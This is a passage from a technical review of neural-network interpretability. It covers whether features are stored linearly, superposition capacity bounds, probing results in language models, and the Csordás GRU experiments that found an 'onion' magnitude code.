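| Red circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | −2 | 0 | −0.96 |

Changing a circle to a square adds 2 to the neuron's preactivation for both red and blue pictures. After ReLU, the same change adds 2 for red pictures and nothing for blue ones, so ReLU has created an interaction between shape and colour. Tanh keeps the two changes equal, but only because the preactivations are centred on zero. If they were all 1 higher, the change after tanh would be 0.23 for red and 1.52 for blue. Across many neurons, unequal changes like these make the direction that represents shape depend on colour.

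For erf, ReLU and leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them), there is a proof that this can only weaken alignment. In an infinitely wide layer,

α_after = A · α_before, with A between 0 and 1

The proof uses the fact that the similarity of two activations in such a layer depends only on the correlation ρ between their preactivations. For all three functions, this similarity equals a constant plus a sum of powers of ρ with no negative coefficients. Raising all the correlations to the same power never increases the size of the score, and neither does adding such powers with positive weights.

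If shape and colour are equally strong, centred and free of interaction, the score is 1 before the activation function. ReLU reduces it to 0.47, while erf leaves it at 1. But the law covers only the activation step. The next matrix can remove the interaction that the activation function introduced, so a network with activation functions does not necessarily become less consistent from layer to layer.

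### Removing the activation function in DINOv3 and Gemma 4

The exact solutions are for linear networks with squared error and two concepts. Language models have attention, gates and a residual stream, and they train on a different loss with many more concepts. Tests on pretrained transformers therefore mainly concern the attenuation law, which doesn't depend on how the network learned.

Researchers ran DINOv3, a 24-block vision transformer from Meta, on 4,000 pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. In one block at a time, they replaced the MLP's activation function with the identity function and measured the shape score in the residual stream just after that block. This raised the score or left it unchanged at every layer. In the unmodified model, the score also increased from earlier to later layers, as the depth law would predict for targets more consistent than the inputs.

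The language test used Gemma 4 E2B, an open Google model with 35 blocks. It treated 18 language pairs, such as English and Spanish, as concepts, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". For each word pair, the researchers subtracted one word's vector in the final residual stream from the other's. A concept's score was the average cosine similarity among its 80 differences. They also trained a linear probe on 40 of the word pairs to tell the two languages apart, and tested it on the other 40. They repeated both measurements with a linear activation function in the last block.

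| | Original model | Activation function made linear |
|---|---|---|
| Average abstraction score | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Average probe accuracy on new pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The abstraction score rose for all 18 concepts. Probe accuracy rose or stayed the same for 17 and fell for the French-Spanish concept, from 85.0% to 83.8%. These accuracy changes are small. Each concept has only 80 test words, so one word changes accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, and the average gain per concept is less than one word. The concepts also overlap, since 15 of the 18 pair English with another language.

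The result agrees with the attenuation law but doesn't test it directly. The proof compares a layer just before and just after its activation function, whereas these measurements come from the residual stream, which also contains the outputs of all earlier blocks. The proof also doesn't cover GELU, the activation function in these models. A gated MLP passes one linear function of the stream through the activation function and multiplies the result by another linear function. Removing the activation function still leaves a product of two linear functions, so the MLP isn't linear.

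The original model's average score of 0.207 is far below what a fixed direction for each concept would produce, yet the probes were right 94% of the time on words they had not seen. Each word pair's difference is mostly specific to that pair, but probes can detect the small part that all pairs share. High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a concept adds the same vector in every context.

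### Tanh and gates in recurrent networks

Alleman and colleagues found more consistent directions in networks with saturating activation functions than in ReLU networks. This is evidence against a general rule that saturating functions favour nonlinear codes, which one might expect because ReLU at least leaves positive numbers unchanged. The result may not apply to GRUs, which use the saturating functions tanh and the sigmoid σ, because the networks studied were feedforward classifiers and a GRU also multiplies its state by its gates.

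Multiplication can create an interaction directly. Suppose two coordinates of the state both hold s, and the gates multiply them by 0.9 and 0.3 when the picture is red and by 0.3 and 0.9 when it is blue. The shape direction is then (0.9, 0.3) for red and (0.3, 0.9) for blue, and the abstraction score is 0.6. If the two gates were always equal to each other, they would change only the length of the shape vector, and the score would stay at 1.

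This also means the score can't detect a magnitude code. In the toy onion model, switching the second token always moves the memory by the same vector, so that token's abstraction score is a perfect 1, although no linear probe with a single threshold can read it. The formula for probe errors doesn't reflect this failure because it uses a different threshold for each context. A recurrent network with tanh units could have fully consistent directions and still store its tokens by magnitude.

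## How many features fit, and what scale changes

The magnitude codes of recurrent networks store several tokens in the dimensions that one token would otherwise take up. Language models plausibly need many more features than they have dimensions, so their features would also have to share dimensions. Whether this shortage of dimensions favours linear codes depends mostly on how many features are active at once and how much error the rest of the network can tolerate.

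### Sharing a dimension

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in 2022 with a toy network whose input is the list of feature values z itself. It compresses m values into d dimensions and then tries to reproduce them:

h = Wz

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When most features were usually zero, the trained networks gave some features a dimension of their own, made others share dimensions and dropped the rest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two independent yes-or-no features in one dimension. The network stores h = z₁ − z₂ and recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This is correct unless both features are active, when they cancel and both outputs are zero.

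If each feature is active in 5% of inputs, both are active in one input out of 400, and sharing gives an expected squared error of 0.005. Storing only the first feature and always answering 0 for the second gives an error of 0.05, which is ten times larger. Sharing does better here because the features rarely interfere.

The ReLU is essential to this result. The best linear prediction of z₁ from h explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are, because h varies just as much with z₂. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) therefore distinguishes linear superposition, where a linear decoder can recover a feature's value, from nonlinear superposition, where it can't. (The type of probe matters too. A linear probe with a threshold at h = 0.5 classifies z₁ correctly in 399 inputs out of 400, so the same code looks half-readable to a regression and almost perfect to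 a classifier.)

Some combinations of features produce the same activation, so no decoder can tell them apart. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours. They represent red, green and blue as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that equal amounts of all three cancel. A dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with (1, 2/3, 2/3) then have the same activation. If at most two of the three can be active, each activation corresponds to only one colour, but the network can no longer represent salmon, which needs all three.

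Sharing dimensions doesn't help with every feature. In a simpler toy model by Scherlis and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues also describe, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, meaning that rare, extreme values account for more of their variation than in a normal distribution. A yes-or-no feature meets this condition if it is active in less than about 21% of inputs or more than about 79%.

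### The price of linear access

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features, of which at most k are active in any text. Each active feature has a value between −1 and 1. The layer represents the feature values z linearly, as Az, and a decoder must recover every value to within ε for every possible combination.

If the decoder may be nonlinear, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder recovers the feature values exactly by finding the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation.

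Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that on the order of k² log m are enough.

The upper bound comes from giving each feature a random d-dimensional vector with entries ±1/√d, used both to represent the feature and to read it. In enough dimensions, every pair of these vectors has an inner product smaller than ε/k, so the k active features together cause an error of less than ε. The calculation implies that 4k² ln m / ε² dimensions are enough for m features.

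The proof of the lower bound uses the m × m matrix of inner products bᵢ · aⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and each off-diagonal entry is the response of feature i's probe to feature j. The matrix has rank at most d because the vectors have d entries. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that such a matrix can't have low rank unless some off-diagonal entry is large. So if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are enough of these pairs for some probe to respond this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so a text with k of these same-sign features active and no others produces an error above ε.

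Here are the formulas for a million features and ε = 1/2, the largest tolerance at which a threshold can still separate 0 from 1:

| Active features | Nonlinear decoding: k ln(m/k) | Linear, necessary: (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | Linear, enough: 4k² ln m / ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 | 104 | 1,989 |
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 22,105 |
| 30 | 312 | 2,756 | 198,943 |

The second and third columns leave out constant factors that the theorems don't specify, so only their growth is meaningful. From 3 to 30 active features, the nonlinear formula grows 8-fold, while the two linear ones grow 26-fold and 100-fold. With 30 active features, the true requirement for linear decoding is between an unknown multiple of 2,756 and 198,943.

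The total number of features matters much less, because it enters only through its logarithm. With ten active features, increasing the total from a million to a billion raises the last column from 22,105 to 33,157. In this sense, a layer can store exponentially many features and still give linear access to them.

Garg and colleagues also show that using a single neuron as the decoder doesn't avoid the quadratic growth. Essentially the same lower bound applies when the features are binary and the decoder only has to put them on the right side of a threshold. It also applies when the decoder adds a bias and a nondecreasing activation function, such as ReLU.

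Features can remain linearly accessible even when their representation vectors are similar, so the lower bound can't be proved just by showing that many vectors in few dimensions must point in similar directions. In one construction, Garg and colleagues add the same long vector to every representation vector and a second long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe vector. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet every feature remains linearly accessible. The construction needs more dimensions, but by a factor that depends on neither k nor m.

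### Ordinary inputs and worst cases

These bounds hold for every combination of k features, including the one that interferes most with a given probe. On an ordinary input, some features raise the probe's reading and others lower it. Random unit vectors in d dimensions have inner products of about 1/√d, so the total interference from k features is about k/√d if they all shift the reading in the same direction, but typically only √(k/d) if their signs are random. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 active features, the interference is 1 in the first case, as large as the signal, and 0.1 in the second.

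Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this into a bound. If the feature vectors are random and there is no other noise, linear decoding keeps every reading within ε with probability 1 − δ when

d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ) / ε²

For a million features, ε = 1/2 and a failure rate of 1%, this gives 459 dimensions for 3 active features, 1,529 for 10 and 4,587 for 30. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could then handle 26 active features on ordinary inputs, while the worst-case construction guarantees only 4. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap for yes-or-no features and a decoder with one ReLU step. The decoder can handle up to about d/log m active features for random combinations, but only about √d in the worst case, even when the feature vectors are spread as evenly as possible.

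The quadratic requirement therefore applies to a network that must be reliable on all combinations of features, including ones that never occur in text. Training on text does little to encourage reliability on those. But the bound for ordinary inputs assumes that which features occur together is unrelated to the directions of their vectors. Vompa mentions that "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, which helps the network read both when they appear together but makes "Christmas in July" harder to read.

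In both formulas, reducing the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the number of dimensions required by 100. Other noise uses up part of the same tolerance, and the amount of noise that Vompa can allow in each dimension shrinks as the square root of log m grows.

### Interference as a reason for linear codes

Interference adds the same error to a linear probe's output whatever the value of the probe's own feature. With a nonlinear code, the effect of interference can depend on what else the activation contains, and a small error in the activation can change the output completely. This suggests that superposition pushes networks toward linear codes.

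The toy onion model illustrates the danger. With three tokens, the decoder has to identify which band of values the coefficient c of token a lies in. Suppose unrelated features shift c by 0.1. The decoder still reads the first token correctly, because its bands are 0.44 apart and the tolerance is therefore 0.22. It also reads the second correctly, with a tolerance of 0.12, but sometimes misreads the third, where the tolerance is only 0.08. By the ninth token the tolerance is about 0.0003. If each position had its own direction at full size, the tolerance would be 0.5 for every token.

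Vompa gives a more extreme example, in which a network stores the k largest feature values with their index numbers. This takes only about k dimensions, but a small error in an index returns a different feature. The code is also discontinuous, which makes it hard for gradient descent to find.

Nonlinearity alone doesn't make a code fragile, which weakens the argument. The earlier code that represented "no" as 0 and "yes" as either 2 or −2 can tolerate any error below 1, the same as a linear code that uses 0 and 2. A code's robustness depends on how far apart it keeps the values that the network must distinguish. Nonlinear codes tend to be fragile when they save dimensions by packing those values closely together. No theorem yet shows that linear codes are the most robust choice for a given number of dimensions, and Garg and colleagues leave the capacity of nonlinear codes as an open question.

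The argument also applies only when interference is substantial. With k = 10 other active features in a layer of d = 1,000 dimensions, the interference is about √(k/d) = 0.1, which is enough to damage the third token in an onion representation. If no other features are active, a small network trained on one task can use this representation with only rounding errors.

### Crowding as a reason for nonlinear decoding

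The bounds also support the opposite conclusion. If linear access requires more dimensions, a network with too few dimensions could perform better without it.

The fragility argument concerns how a network writes features into an activation, while the dimension bounds assume it writes them as a weighted sum and concern how they are decoded. Compressed sensing keeps that linear representation and changes only the decoder. Its decoder is also stable, as Vompa notes, so under suitable conditions on the feature vectors, small noise produces a proportionally small error. A crowded network could therefore still represent features linearly even if they were no longer linearly accessible.

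How much it would gain depends on the number of active features. Leaving out constants, the results for random feature vectors are:

| Active features | Linear decoding | Nonlinear decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than √(d/log m) | Works for every combination | Works for every combination |
| Between √(d/log m) and d/log m | Works for most combinations | Works for every combination |
| More than d/log m | Fails even on ordinary inputs | Fails once k log(m/k) exceeds d |

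Nonlinear decoding has its clearest advantage in the middle row, for rare combinations that matter. On ordinary inputs, both kinds of decoding need dimensions roughly in proportion to k log m, so nonlinear decoding mostly saves a constant factor. It saves more if the network needs precise values, because without noise nonlinear recovery is exact with no extra dimensions.

This decoding takes more computation than a single neuron can do, because finding the smallest sum of absolute values is an optimisation problem. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative decoding of this type over several layers, but the proof doesn't show that trained transformers do.

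A test on Qwen3-4B, an open language model from Alibaba, provides some indirect evidence about how densely models store features. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned feature vectors, and put the rewritten activations back into the model. With 32 features per activation, an ordinary one-step encoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. An encoder that repeatedly found and subtracted the largest remaining feature raised it by only 0.041. Another iterative encoder, which adjusts all its estimates together, did no better than the one-step version and got worse with more steps, raising the loss by 0.132 after 16. The subtracting encoder's advantage could mean that the model stores features too densely for one linear step to recover, but the other iterative encoder's results count against this explanation. Vompa attributes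 the advantage to a few features being much larger than the rest, which makes it useful to subtract them first.

### Room and crowding in wider models

Larger models have more dimensions in which to represent features, but also more weights with which to compute them, so they aren't necessarily more linear. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on networks of fixed depth that must be able to compute any member of a certain family of logical tasks. With a fixed number of bits per weight, such a network can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. This is far below the exponential number that a layer can store, but it grows much faster than the width d. The result doesn't limit every network, since a single specialised function may need fewer resources. But it shows that doubling a model's width could plausibly more than double the number of features it uses.

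For linear access, the number of active features matters more than the total. If a network's width doubles, the bound for ordinary inputs allows about twice as many active features at the same accuracy, but the worst-case bound allows only about 41% more. A wider model becomes easier to read linearly if its number of active features grows more slowly than the applicable bound allows, and harder if it grows faster.

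In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the 2022 toy model on 10,000 equally common features, with 50 active on average. Narrow networks represented some features at roughly full size and dropped the others, even though nothing distinguished the two groups. Wider networks represented more features, and at a critical width they represented all of them. In both theory and experiment, this width grew in proportion to k log(m/k), where m is the total number of features and k is the average number active.

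The networks always represented more than one feature per dimension, and this ratio was highest near the critical width. Up to that width, wider networks were more crowded because they used the extra dimensions for features that narrower networks dropped. Beyond it, there were no more features to add, and interference fell as width increased. A network trained on a small fixed task, like the GRUs that Csordás and colleagues widened, runs out of new features at a relatively small width.

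When Guo and colleagues made some features rarer than others, the networks represented the rare ones last and the critical width increased. Language may have a long tail of rare features, which would also increase the critical width. No one knows whether current language models are above or below theirs. The toy model also assumes that features are directions, so it can't show a network switching to a nonlinear code.

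### Measurements in language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) predicts that when superposition is strong, loss falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the model's width. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in open language models, close to the predicted 1. But the study treats each token as a feature and measures overlaps only in the unembedding. The vocabulary size sets the number of features there, so the ratio of features to dimensions falls almost automatically as models get wider. That may not be true in the middle layers.

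Guo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Sarkar and Deka trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width, the narrow models' loss reached a floor, which fits the idea that they had dropped features. The result does not show whether the features they kept were linear.

Probing studies mostly find better linear decoding in larger models:

| Study | What the linear probes predicted | Result |
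|---|---|---|
| *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) | Whether a sentence is grammatical, on 67 datasets | Probes succeeded on 13.4% of datasets for Pythia-14m and 94.0% for Qwen3-14B |
| *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) | Six properties, such as awareness of being evaluated | Average accuracy was 0.63 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.85 with 14 billion and about 1.00 with 30 billion |
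| *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) | Pairings that the prompt itself sets up | Accuracy rose during training in Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but stayed flat with 160 and 410 million |

Across the 25 models in the grammaticality study, size was the best predictor of success. Size isn't the only factor, though. In the metacognition study, a Llama 4 model of comparable size averaged only 0.74 and scored below chance on one property.

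These results don't show that larger models have less interference, because a small model may not have learned the feature, in which case no probe would find it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing linear and nonlinear probes on the same features across a range of model sizes. *PoolBench* (2026) compares the two kinds of probe in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The concepts that were hard for linear probes were usually also hard for probes with a hidden layer, and both did little better than guessing on them. The study included no smaller or much larger models, so it can't show how this changes with scale.

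None of these studies measures how the number of active features grows with width, so the ratio that the bounds depend on remains unknown. Counting the features in a sparse autoencoder wouldn't directly give this ratio, because an autoencoder can split one of the model's features into several, as Shi and colleagues point out.

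## The GRU experiments that found a magnitude code

Bounds on how many features fit don't determine which code a crowded network will learn. In work presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs of six widths on one memory task and searched each network's state for the code it had learned. They also trained GRUs that didn't receive their own output while answering, and in narrow networks this changed the code as much as extra width did.

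### The repeat task

The network reads a sequence of random tokens, then a marker, and has to reproduce the sequence. The sequence has a random length from 1 to 9, and its tokens come from a set of 30 and can repeat. As the network answers, each token it produces becomes its next input. This is autoregressive decoding, or "feedback" for short, and language models generate text the same way.

The network has to produce its answer from a single vector, its state at the end of the input. Csordás and colleagues chose the GRU over the more widely used LSTM because a GRU has one state vector to edit and an LSTM has two. The output layer is a matrix followed by a softmax, and the training loss covers only the answer, not the input tokens.

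The training set had a million sequences, and the test set had 5,000 that did not appear in training. Nearly all the test sequences must therefore have four or more tokens, because a million random sequences include virtually every one- and two-token sequence and about 98% of the three-token ones. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right. Over five training runs, the GRUs answered an average of 95% of sequences correctly at width 48, 97% at width 64 and essentially all at widths 128, 256, 512 and 1,024.

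### Swapping subspaces

The obvious way to solve the task is to give each position its own subspace of the state. To test for this, Csordás and colleagues tried to assemble a sequence from the states of two others. Suppose the target is a, c, d, b, and the positions to replace are one and three. The base sequence has random tokens at those positions, such as e, c, f, b. The source sequence has the correct tokens there and random ones elsewhere, such as a, g, d, h. If each position has its own subspace, copying the contents of subspaces one and three from the source's state into the base's should make the network output a, c, d, b.

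The subspaces may not line up with individual entries of the state, so the researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the state and assigns each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. Unassigned coordinates can hold other information, such as the length of the sequence. Positions can receive different numbers of coordinates, which makes sense because every sequence has a token at position one, but only one in nine has a token at position nine. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation and the assignment to make the swaps succeed, while the GRU's weights stay fixed.

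The swaps produced exactly the target sequence in 100% of cases at width 1,024 and 91% at width 512, but only 18% at width 256 and almost never in narrower networks.

A magnitude code has to fail this test. For example, a two-token code might store b as (1, 0) and c as (0, 1), with position one at full size and position two at one tenth. The base sequence b, c then has state (1, 0.1), the source c, b has state (0.1, 1), and the target b, b has state (1.1, 0). Copying a subspace from the source can't move the base's state further from the source's. The second entry minus the first is −0.9 in the base and 0.9 in the source, so after the swap it is at least −0.9. In the target it is −1.1, so no choice of subspace can produce the target's state.

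But a failed swap doesn't prove that a network uses a magnitude code. Csordás and colleagues next considered a linear alternative, in which the state stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. The sequence a, c, d, b would become (a, c), (c, d) and (d, b). When a network with feedback receives c as input, it can find the pair that starts with c and output d. This lookup is ambiguous if a token occurs more than once with different successors. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tokens require something more than pairs, and about 64% of nine-token sequences repeat a token within their first eight positions.

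The pair test replaces one token at a time. Each replacement changes up to two pairs, so the test copies both pairs' subspaces from a source with the same neighbouring tokens. These swaps worked in 97% of cases at width 256 and 54% at width 128, but only 1% at widths 64 and 48. They also worked in the widest networks, but this isn't additional evidence for pairs, because any network with position subspaces passes the pair test.

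The pair test is easier than the position test, which changes about half the tokens at once. If a single swap worked 60% of the time, three swaps would all work only about 22% of the time, so the gap between 18% and 97% at width 256 exaggerates the difference between the two hypotheses. This doesn't affect the narrowest networks, where both tests failed almost completely.

### Scaling token vectors

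The gates suggested a third hypothesis, since at width 64 the channels closed gradually and together, as an onion representation requires, and not sharply at different positions as at width 1,024. (The wide network's gates followed the same pattern for every input, and its subspaces lined up with the state's own entries.)

To test for an onion representation, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector E for each token and a scale s for each position, and replaced a token at position j by adding a scaled difference:

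h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])

sⱼ = g ⊙ γʲ + βj + b

Here g, γ, β and b are learned vectors with one entry per channel, and the power acts on each entry separately. The token vectors are the same at every position. In a channel with g = 2.5, γ = 0.4 and the other two at zero, the scales are 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on, as in the toy onion model. Changing the second token from b to c would then add 0.4(c − b).

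The full results, in percent, are:

| Width | Task accuracy | Position swap | Pair swap | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

(In their introduction, Csordás and colleagues list width 128 among the networks that store tokens in position-specific subspaces. Their own result of 1% doesn't support that.)

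As a control, fixing γ and β at 1 lowered the success rate to 21%. The scale could still change with position, but only in equal steps, so the drop shows that the exponential term matters.

The scaled difference depends only on the position and the two tokens involved, so its success at width 64 is evidence that having token c at position two adds roughly the same vector whatever the other tokens are. Garg and colleagues call this linear representation. If the narrow networks violate the linear representation hypothesis, it is because they lack linear accessibility.

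The high success rates in the last column are more surprising for wide networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the scaled difference works there because the gates in all the networks start open and then close in order. The formula can't reproduce a sharp closing in a single channel. For instance, no choice of its four numbers gives the weights 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. But channels can have different decay rates, and together they can approximate a sharp closing.

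More generally, suppose that a GRU's gates depend only on position and its candidate vectors only on the current token. Its state is then a sum in which each token contributes a fixed vector, multiplied channel by channel by weights for its position. The scaled difference has this form whether the channels close all at once or one at a time. Its success therefore shows only that the state is roughly a sum of reusable token vectors. Identifying a magnitude code takes other evidence that the positions differ mainly in scale.

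A further risk is that a flexible enough intervention can make almost any network appear to implement almost any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for interventions that can apply any invertible function to a network's activations before swapping parts of them. The proof needs some fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations. The paper also tested such swaps on a task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. They succeeded 100% of the time on untrained, randomly initialised language models.

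The scaled difference is much more restricted. At width 64 it has 2,176 adjustable numbers, whereas a separate vector for every token at every position would need 17,280. It also failed more than half the time on some networks of the same width that had learned a different code. The objection is more serious for the broader proposal to search for nonlinear features, because researchers would need a principled limit on which functions to allow.

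### What the probes could read

Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the input sequence from the state at the end of the input. A linear probe and an MLP probe each predicted all positions at once. On the width-64 GRUs with feedback, the linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and the MLP probe 4%.

A third probe decoded the tokens one at a time. At each step, a small MLP identified the most prominent token, and the probe subtracted that token's learned vector, scaled for the current position. This recovered 97% of sequences. A newly trained GRU with feedback recovered 98%, while a GRU that received no feedback during decoding recovered 25%.

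The contrast is strong, but a linear probe that scores 1% could still read many individual tokens correctly. The scores appear to be for whole sequences, because random guessing would get about 3% of individual tokens right. A probe that gets each token right half the time would recover a whole sequence of six or seven tokens only about 1% of the time. In an onion representation, a linear probe should read position one well, since that token has the largest scale. Scores for individual positions would test this prediction.

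Csordás and colleagues' decoder without feedback recovered a quarter of the sequences at width 64 and 86% at width 128, so their conclusion that such a decoder can't decode an onion representation at all is too strong. A large enough nonlinear probe could in principle read every position, as in the toy onion model. The experiment shows only that probes of the sizes they used did not learn to do this.

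With feedback, the linear probe's score rose steadily with width, from 1% at width 64 to 31% at 128, 89% at 256 and 99% at 1,024. At width 256, the position swaps worked only 18% of the time, despite the probe's high score. Both results are possible because tokens can be linearly accessible without having subspaces that a rotation could separate. In the earlier cat and happy example, linear probes can read both features exactly from the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), but no rotation puts the two vectors in different coordinates, because they aren't at right angles. The swaps alone suggest that the change to a linear code happens between widths 256 and 512, but the probe results suggest that most of it happens between 64 and 256.

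Some tools for language models also extract and subtract features one at a time. For example, the sparse autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) works like the subtracting encoder that Vompa tested on Qwen3-4B. Each step is a linear projection, but the remainder depends nonlinearly on the original activation, so the autoencoder can find features that a linear encoder would miss.

Matching pursuit, the standard procedure, would still have trouble with an onion representation. The toy model scales the tokens in positions one, two and three by 1, 0.4 and 0.16, so it stores the sequence a, b, a as 1.16a + 0.4b. Matching pursuit would subtract all of the 1.16a, then the 0.4b, and report each token once. The peeling probe subtracts only 1·a, the amount for position one, which leaves 0.16a for position three. To recover repeated tokens, a peeling method needs the scales as well as the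 directions.

### Removing the feedback

Csordás and colleagues then trained GRUs that received only a filler token as input while they answered. The task, the range of widths and the output layer were the same. At width 64 the results, in percent, were:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 97 | 100 |
| Position swap | 0 | 37 |
| Pair swap | 1 | 95 |
| Scaled difference | 87 | 41 |
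| Linear probe | 1 | 89 |
| MLP probe | 4 | 95 |
| Peeling probe | 97 | 96 |

A GRU of the same size learned a mostly linear code when it had no feedback. At width 128 without feedback, the position swaps worked in 100% of cases and the linear probe recovered 98% of sequences. With feedback, these figures fell to 1% and 31%.

This control also shows that distributed alignment search can find subspaces in a state with only 64 dimensions, so a weakness in the method is unlikely to explain why it failed on the width-64 GRUs with feedback. The control is less useful at width 48, where the GRUs without feedback averaged 88% on the task and varied widely between training runs. None of the three interventions worked on them in more than 24% of cases.

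The peeling probe did nearly as well on the linear code at width 64 as on the onion code, so peeling alone, like the scaled difference, can't identify a magnitude code. The evidence for a magnitude code is that peeling works while linear probes and subspace swaps fail.

The pair test may not require stored pairs. This could explain the pair result, which seems odd at first because the proposed reason for storing pairs was that feedback makes them useful for lookup. If positions two and three share some channels, swapping position two alone would also carry over information from position three. The pair test avoids this problem because the neighbouring tokens are the same in the source and the base, so overlap between neighbouring positions would be enough to pass it.

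Feedback probably matters because peeling an onion requires the network to identify the largest token before each subtraction. The output layer already does this when it chooses an answer, and feedback returns that choice as an input, so the GRU only has to turn a known token into the right vector. Without feedback, the GRU has to pick the largest of 30 possible tokens within its own state update, and this nonlinear step is hard to reproduce with only one layer of tanh units.

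The role of width is less clear. Csordás and colleagues argue that a linear code has to distinguish 300 directions, one for every combination of token and position, while an onion needs only 30 directions at different scales. (With 30 tokens and 9 positions, there are 270 combinations.) This explains why an onion might be easier to learn in 64 dimensions, but not why it would be necessary, since the GRU without feedback stored the same combinations in the same number of dimensions and made essentially no errors.

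The number of directions isn't a strict limit in any case. Thirty tokens fit in a plane if their vectors point 12 degrees apart around a circle, and a linear output layer can identify each one by giving it the highest score. Nine such planes take up 18 dimensions. This code would be sensitive to noise, so a network might well do better with more dimensions, but 64 is far above the minimum. Width more plausibly affects which solution gradient descent finds. At width 48 the onion may also have an advantage, since the GRUs with feedback did better on the task than those without.

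With the same cell and task, either widening the state or removing the feedback was enough to make the code linear. Gates permit a magnitude code, but training produced one only in narrow GRUs that decoded with feedback. Csordás and colleagues didn't test a network without gates, so their results don't show that gates are necessary. They also didn't vary the number of tokens or positions, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the width at which the code changes depends on how much the network has to store.

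### The output layer reads one token at a time

These GRUs have the kind of output layer assumed in the theories that derive linear features from next-token prediction, an inner product followed by a softmax. Those theories apply to the last activation, which in these GRUs is also the state that holds the remembered sequence. An onion representation is still consistent with the theories.

As in the toy onion model, the softmax constrains only what the output layer reads at the current step. At the first step of the GRU's answer, the output layer reads the token at position one, which has the largest scale. The GRU then subtracts that token, so at the next step the token at position two has the largest scale and the output layer can read it linearly too.

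Training shapes how the GRU stores position two, because errors in the second answer affect the weights that produced the earlier state. But this influence passes through a GRU update, which is nonlinear and, with feedback, also receives the first token as input. The loss does not reward the network for making position two linearly readable before that update.

The GRUs without feedback had the same kind of output layer, the same loss and the same target sequences, yet they stored the tokens mostly linearly. The softmax objective is therefore compatible with both codes and can't explain why a network learns one rather than the other. A theory like that of Jiang and colleagues also hardly applies to this task, because it concerns concepts such as gender that many word pairs share, while the tokens in the repeat task are arbitrary symbols with no attributes in common.

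### Limits and later work

Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, though they expect the same codes in other gated networks such as LSTMs and suspect that transformers and state space models could learn them too. They acknowledge that the onion appeared only in small networks and may not matter for large ones, but argue that a language model may be under similar pressure to compress because it has to represent an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream. Their own control weakens this argument, because a narrow state didn't lead to an onion unless the network also had a way to peel it.

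Later papers have mostly cited the experiment without repeating it, and some describe it inaccurately. Lee and colleagues list it as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis and describe the encoded feature as token position. More precisely, the GRUs store tokens, and the scale indicates each token's position. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites it for findings in "recurrent networks and reduced-scale LLMs", although the experiment included no language models.

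The closest follow-up work concerns recurrent networks without gates. Sharma (2025), in *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs*, trained such networks on a delay task, in which the network must output each input number a fixed number of steps after receiving it. If the state is h, the simplest of these networks computes

hₜ = W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ

A number that arrived s steps ago has been multiplied by the matrix W_h s times. If W_h just scaled everything by 0.4, numbers of different ages would differ only in scale, as tokens do in an onion. But a full matrix can also rotate the state, which a gate can't do. Sharma found that in the best two-dimensional linear networks, each number's vector rotates and shrinks at every step, tracing a spiral.

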